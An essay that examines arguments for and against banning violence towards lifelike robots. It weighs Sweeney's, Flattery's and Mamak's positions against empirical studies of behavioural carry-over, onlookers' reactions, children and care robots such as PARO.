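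In Harrell and Traeger's *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, people who had played a cooperation game with an uncooperative bot went on to cooperate less with other people. Interacting with bots also reduced participants' empathic concern, even though the bots were simple programs. This resembles the coarsening Kant feared, but it came from contact with bots and being let down by them, not from treating them cruelly.

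Hye-young Kim of the London School of Economics (LSE) and Ann McGill of the University of Chicago studied how seeing humanlike machines affects attitudes towards people. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) reports that participants who saw robots display emotional behaviour, such as dancing, were more likely to support harsh working conditions, such as replacing workers' meals with shakes. Robots with extreme abilities unlike any human's had the reverse effect. Kim and McGill suggest that people come to see humans and humanlike machines as more similar, and so think less of the humans. If they are right, a ban on hurting robots would not prevent this harm, since nobody in these studies mistreated a robot. A ban could even add to the harm by encouraging people to class robots with humans.

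Good behaviour may also spread. In a review for the Sentience Institute, Manoli and Pauketat describe a 2021 study by Peter and colleagues in which people who interacted with a more helpful, generous robot gave more to other humans than those who interacted with a less generous one. This study also tests the effects of contact, but with a robot rather than a chatbot.

Sweeney cites one study of children in support of the wrong conclusion. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) had an animated assistant teach 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. When other speakers then slowed their speech, 77% of the children said "bungo" unprompted to a second assistant, 68% to a parent in the laboratory and 18% to a researcher they didn't know.

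Sweeney says in a footnote that what children practise with such agents does not appear to cross over into their conversations with humans. This fits how the children spoke to the researcher, but not how they spoke to their parents. Guingrich and Graziano cite the same study as evidence that children's way of talking to assistants carries over to people. Their reading is closer to the results but leaves out how the children used the word. They used it matter-of-factly with the assistant, but most treated it as a joke with their parents. One of the few who used it with the researcher hesitated first and remarked, "You're kinda acting like the robots". The children carried the habit over but still distinguished between people and machines. The study was small, had no comparison group and involved a nonsense word, so it doesn't show whether children would distinguish as well between kicking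 a robot and kicking a person.

None of these studies shows that the effects last. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues review much of this work and propose that people who get used to giving curt orders to compliant chatbots may start treating one another the same way. They present this "norm leakage" as a hypothesis and say it is unclear how long the effects last or how large they are in the real world. They mention a four-week study in which heavier users of AI socialised less with real people, but the study had no group that went without AI. They, too, are worried about contact and convenience rather than cruelty.

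### Seeing the machine as conscious

Guingrich and Graziano think that carry-over depends on people seeing a machine as conscious. They suggest that dealing with a machine that seems to have a mind activates the same mental model, or schema, that people use for one another, so how people treat the machine affects how they treat humans. They support this with an experiment by Velez and colleagues with 184 participants. People whose partner in a video game treated them well gave more to a stranger afterwards if they believed the partner was human than if they believed it was a computer.

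Guingrich and Graziano add that people can see a mind in a machine without being aware of it. So even if carry-over requires a machine that seems conscious, it might still happen with robots that people don't believe can feel pain, which are the only robots Sweeney's argument covers. In a 2019 study by Jaime Banks, 469 people judged an agent called Ray, which was either a human or one of three machines. Banks asked them directly whether Ray had a mind, and also tested whether they explained its behaviour in terms of thoughts and beliefs. People implicitly credited the humanlike machines with minds, but this did not correlate with their answers to the direct question.

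Someone may therefore sincerely deny that a robot feels pain and still respond to it with the schema they use for people. Sweeney's restriction concerns what people explicitly believe, so it doesn't exclude such cases. Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019) agree with Flattery that disbelief need not prevent carry-over. In *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, they imagine a robot that struggles, staggers, tries to flee and turns to bystanders for help. They think it could prompt pity or cruelty in a way that fictional characters do not.

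Guingrich and Graziano's account is a hypothesis, and the caption experiments do not fit it well. In those experiments, people judged more harshly after working with a partner they took for an AI than after working with one they took for a person. Perhaps people pick up brusque habits from machines they regard as tools, but cruelty to a machine carries over to people only if the machine seems to suffer. To find out, researchers would have to vary how conscious a robot seems while people mistreat it, and then observe how those people treat someone else.

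## Onlookers, children and the case for a law

Even if violence towards robots makes nobody more violent towards people, it may upset those who see it, and Darling counts their distress among the reasons for a law. Sweeney replies by comparing it to boxing, in which two people beat each other, sometimes causing serious injury, while a crowd cheers and millions watch on television, including children. She argues that if viewers' distress were reason enough to ban violence towards robots, it would also be reason enough to ban violent sport, and she doubts that such a ban would do any good.

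Sweeney considers the objection that violence is essential to boxing but not to dealing with robots. She accepts the difference but says it doesn't matter here, because the question is whether distress to viewers is enough by itself to justify a ban. She is right on that narrow question, but a sensible lawmaker would also ask what people would lose by the ban and how easily viewers could look away. Athletes would lose their sport if boxing were banned, whereas people would lose very little by not being allowed to kick robots in the street.

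Boxing also has the two features Sweeney looks for in acceptable violence: consent and a restricted setting. A robot that feels nothing has no consent to give or withhold, so an attack on it meets the consent condition as far as the robot is concerned. But while boxing fans choose to watch when they buy a ticket or turn on the television, someone walking to work who comes across three men kicking a robot has not agreed to watch.

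A robot attacked in the street lacks the second feature. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, mention a drunk man who assaulted a security robot in a Californian car park, and a robot called Robovie that people obstructed and kicked while it worked in places such as schools and shopping malls. A club where adults paid to smash robots behind closed doors would have both features, so the boxing comparison is a good argument for allowing one. It doesn't show that people should be free to do the same thing at a bus stop, since boxers may also be arrested if they fight in the street.

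### Disgust and the harm principle

Sweeney's case against a law rests on the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, not because an act disgusts them. She adds that restricting liberty can also be seen as a kind of harm. Since a robot without feelings can't be harmed in the relevant sense, a ban can be justified only if it prevents harm to people, and the principle doesn't settle whether an onlooker's distress counts. Later in *On Liberty*, Mill allowed society to prohibit some acts as offences against decency when done in public, though he would have permitted them in private.

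In her 2021 paper Sweeney sorts distasteful acts that arguably harm nobody directly into three categories:

- **Always permitted:** talking with one's mouth full, extreme tattoos, drinking at odd hours.
- **Sometimes restricted:** swearing, shouting, public displays of affection. People may swear, but someone who swears at others in a crowded place may get a caution for disorderly behaviour.
- **Always forbidden:** public urination, public indecency, soliciting, loitering.

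Sweeney thinks that where the law does step in, it is probably because someone can make a case for significant indirect harm. She asks which category the destruction of social robots belongs to, but never assigns it one. She relies on fictional dualism to argue that onlookers' distress doesn't last, so there is no case for significant indirect harm. This puts robot damage among the acts the law should permit, although she calls needless destruction abhorrent.

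Sweeney doesn't say what significant indirect harm public indecency does. Most people who see a naked stranger in the park presumably get over it about as quickly as a cinema audience does a sad film. Many indecency laws therefore fail her test if only lasting distress counts. But if brief distress also counts when people can't easily avoid it, a law against attacking lifelike robots in a busy street might pass.

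Robot damage seems to fit better in the middle category, and Sweeney's later paper lends this some support. She writes that acts can move along a scale from permissible to impermissible depending on their severity and context, and that loud or repeated swearing may lead to a charge where children might be present. Dismembering a screaming humanoid outside a primary school looks like a similar case. This wouldn't necessarily require a law about robots, since the police might be able to use existing rules on disorderly behaviour.

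### Mamak's public ban

Mamak's 2022 proposal would ban violence against robots in public, but not in private. As Flattery notes, Mamak is concerned with the public's discomfort. Mamak models the ban on laws against swearing, nudity and drinking in public, which protect witnesses from things people are free to do at home. Mamak therefore doesn't have to show that robots have moral status, or that people who beat robots go on to beat people.

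Sweeney would object that repulsion alone should not limit anyone's freedom. In a town where most people found tattoos revolting, for example, the same reasoning might force tattooed people to cover up. Mamak's supporters could answer that covering up would burden a tattooed person much more than leaving robots alone would burden anybody. That seems a fair answer, but it makes the case for a ban depend on how much discomfort people actually feel. The proposed ban is also limited to public places, so it would not obviously cover a video that someone films at home, even though many of the best-known cases, such as the Pleo "torture" videos, reached their audience online.

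### What onlookers feel and judge

Bartneck and Keijsers compared how people judged the same abuse when the victim was a human and when it was a robot. A special-effects company had filmed an actor being bullied and then replaced him with a computer-generated copy of Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot. The researchers cut both versions into clips, 14 of which showed abuse ranging from insults to kicks and gunfire. Each participant saw only one version and rated every clip on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant "forbidden", 2 "unacceptable", 3 "frowned upon" and 7 "required".

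Among the 127 people in the main analysis, the average rating was 2.40 for abuse of the human and 2.53 for abuse of the robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true difference could be about a third of a point, which is still small. So people can condemn violence towards a robot about as strongly as violence towards a person. But the researchers didn't tell participants whether the robot could feel pain. Some may have thought it could, and their responses would then fall outside the cases Sweeney discusses.

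Two more clips showed the victim fighting back. Participants found this less acceptable from the robot (2.99) than from the human (3.74). Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves. If so, people who disapprove as much of abusing a robot as of abusing a human don't necessarily regard the two as equals.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) also measured emotions in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*. They showed each of 201 people one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long, and recorded the viewers' faces with webcams. The table gives average ratings for anger and guilt, and the average number of angry expressions lasting less than a second.

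| Robot | What people did to it | Anger | Guilt | Angry expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-like | Broke off its legs one by one | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | Kicked and pushed it over | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Struck, shoved and taunted it | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported more anger about the two humanlike robots than about the spider, even though only the spider lost its legs. This counts against the idea that onlookers mainly dislike seeing things destroyed, which Sweeney offers as part of the explanation for their discomfort. However, the videos also differed in what people did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the robot's shape. Few viewers showed visible anger. The average across all three groups was 0.16 brief angry expressions per person, so at least five viewers in six showed none.

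A second paper, by Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, seems to draw on the same participants, since their number, average age and gender split match. It reports what they wrote about morality and the law. People who had watched the spider mostly rejected special protection, and one remarked that property law already provides it. Viewers of the humanlike robots were more divided. Among the 68 who put relatively more weight on loyalty, authority and purity, roughly 40% supported some legal protection and 60% opposed it. Those who put more weight on care and fairness often made their support conditional, for instance on robots becoming sentient.

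Many participants objected to the abusers' character. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" These objections show how widely people share the intuition behind the indirect argument, but they aren't evidence that it is true.

The studies show that many people disapprove of violence towards humanlike robots and feel some anger when they see it. Sweeney can accept this, because her test is whether the distress lasts, and none of these researchers contacted viewers again a week later. Her claim that the distress fades is also untested. To test it, researchers could show people a robot, an animal and a film character coming to harm, and ask some days later which still bothered them. Until someone does this, Sweeney can reasonably say that those who want to restrict other people's freedom should produce the evidence. This reply is weaker against Mamak's proposal, because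 laws on public decency don't require witnesses to be upset for long.

### Children and the teddy sacrifice

Sweeney accepts that children may need protection from things that adults are free to see. But she points out that society has many ways of discouraging bad behaviour, and that the law is the most extreme. Her example is a parent who teaches a child to destroy all its teddies in a series of sacrificial ceremonies. This would be bad parenting, but it isn't illegal, and she thinks violence towards robots can be treated the same way.

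The teddy example works well against a law on what families do with their own robots. Few people would want the police to investigate how a family treats a teddy, and a motor in the toy would be an odd reason to involve them. The example works less well for children who see strangers attack a robot, since their parents can explain the attack afterwards but may not be able to prevent it. Sweeney also mentions age ratings for films and games, which she says may reflect concern about how fictional violence affects children. Ratings keep some violence away from children without forbidding it to adults. A robot-smashing club could do the same by setting a minimum age, but this wouldn't work for attacks in the street.

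In an online experiment on how parents respond to a child's aggression towards a device, Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, asked parents to watch an actress play an animal-guessing game with a robot, a smart speaker or a tablet, and to imagine that she was their child. In some videos she was aggressive towards the device. The parents' responses varied with how humanlike and alive they thought the device was, and with the form the aggression took. This fits Sweeney's view that disapproval comes in degrees and needs no law. But the parents were only imagining what they would do, and parents who set the bad example themselves, as in Levy's argument, are unlikely to step in.

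### Would a ban burden care robots?

Sweeney's main practical objection to robot rights concerns PARO, a robotic seal that can comfort people who are unable to look after a living thing. She argues that if PARO had the rights of a living thing, regulation would be needed to make sure nobody was abusing it, and it would probably become useless for its purpose. She considers this an unwelcome obstacle in a field that urgently needs innovation.

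This is a strong objection to giving PARO all the rights of a pet, but hardly anyone proposes that. A ban on deliberate cruelty wouldn't require a care home to feed the seal, exercise it or find someone to look after it at weekends. It wouldn't need inspectors either, because the police could wait for complaints. The hardest case is a confused patient who throws PARO across the room. A law could exempt people who don't understand what they are doing, but a cautious manager might still keep the robot away from rough patients, some of whom might benefit from it most. That would be a real drawback, though a much smaller one than Sweeney describes.

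Her worry about innovation is more persuasive when applied to laboratories. Engineers at Boston Dynamics kicked Spot to demonstrate its balance, and the army's landmine robot was built to lose its legs. A general ban on violence against robots would need exceptions for testing, repair and disposal, and a definition of the machines it covered. A ban that applied only in public would avoid most of these problems.

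### Property law and the second beer

Most robots belong to somebody, and the law already forbids people to smash other people's property. Flattery gives two reasons why this isn't enough for supporters of the indirect argument. Property law protects owners from loss, whereas supporters want to stop people from becoming worse people. Property law also lets owners do as they like with their own things. A man may smash his own car's windows, but the proposed law would forbid him to beat his own robot, just as he may not beat his dog.

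Flattery is right that the two kinds of law have different purposes, but they overlap a good deal in practice. Property law already covers hitchBOT and the security robot in the car park. It mainly leaves out violence by owners or with their permission, and abuse that does no damage. In a footnote, Sweeney points out that the punishment for stealing a bicycle doesn't depend on how fond the owner was of it, and she wonders whether "killing" a family's beloved robot should count as ordinary property damage or something more. She leaves the question open. A court could take the family's grief into account without giving the robot any rights.

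Flattery also considers the worry that the indirect argument would justify banning too much. Its second premise is that people should avoid whatever makes them more likely to treat others badly. If that were enough to justify a law, the state would presumably have to ban drinking more than one or two beers, and stressful jobs such as policing. He replies that only very lifelike robots are a serious concern, and that many other moral principles raise the same difficulty, since it is always hard to decide how much of morality to make law.

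The first reply limits which robots the law would cover, but it doesn't answer the comparison with beer. The second is fair, but it doesn't help lawmakers decide where to stop. They could weigh the strength of the evidence against the burden of a ban. The link between alcohol and violence is far better established than any link between beating robots and beating people, yet most countries allow adults to drink, and they punish people for what they do when drunk. By that standard, the evidence on robots is too weak to justify telling people what they may do with their own machines at home.

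### Making fewer lifelike robots

Flattery concludes that supporters of the indirect argument should start with design. If lifelike robots put people at risk, it makes little sense to build many such robots and then pass laws to protect them. He proposes a principle he calls "Minimize Sentient Appearance", under which designers should, other things being equal, make robots that people deal with look and act as little like sentient beings as possible. Kant could not have proposed this for dogs, which are not designed as products. For robots, it would reduce the risk at its source and avoid a divisive change in the law.

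The principle requires more than making it clear that a robot is a machine. Margaret Boden and colleagues had recommended such transparency so that robots don't deceive vulnerable users, and a see-through panel that showed the circuits might meet their recommendation. Flattery wouldn't consider the panel enough, because he thinks that people react to a robot's whimper even when they know exactly what produces it. He doesn't ask designers to eliminate everything that people might treat as a pet, since people have treated even rocks as pets.

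Yang and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from their 2025 experiment. They advise designers to give humanlike features to robots at high risk of abuse, because such features make onlookers more protective. Both pieces of advice could be right, since they have different aims. A humanlike face may protect the robot but, if Flattery is right, also make attacking it worse for the attacker's character.

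Sweeney wants to keep lifelike robots for the good they do. Studies of PARO report that patients and caregivers are less stressed and that patients are more relaxed and sociable. She thinks these benefits depend on people's attachment to the robot, so she rejects the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's advice to avoid humanlike designs. She and Flattery need not disagree about PARO, because he allows exceptions where lifelike features make important healthcare possible. They would disagree about a toy like the Pleo, whose whimper is there only to entertain. Flattery's principle gives the toy's makers a reason to leave the whimper out, which would deprive every child who enjoys it in order to guard against the few who would make the toy whimper on purpose. A ban on cruelty to robots would at least restrict only the people who are cruel to them.
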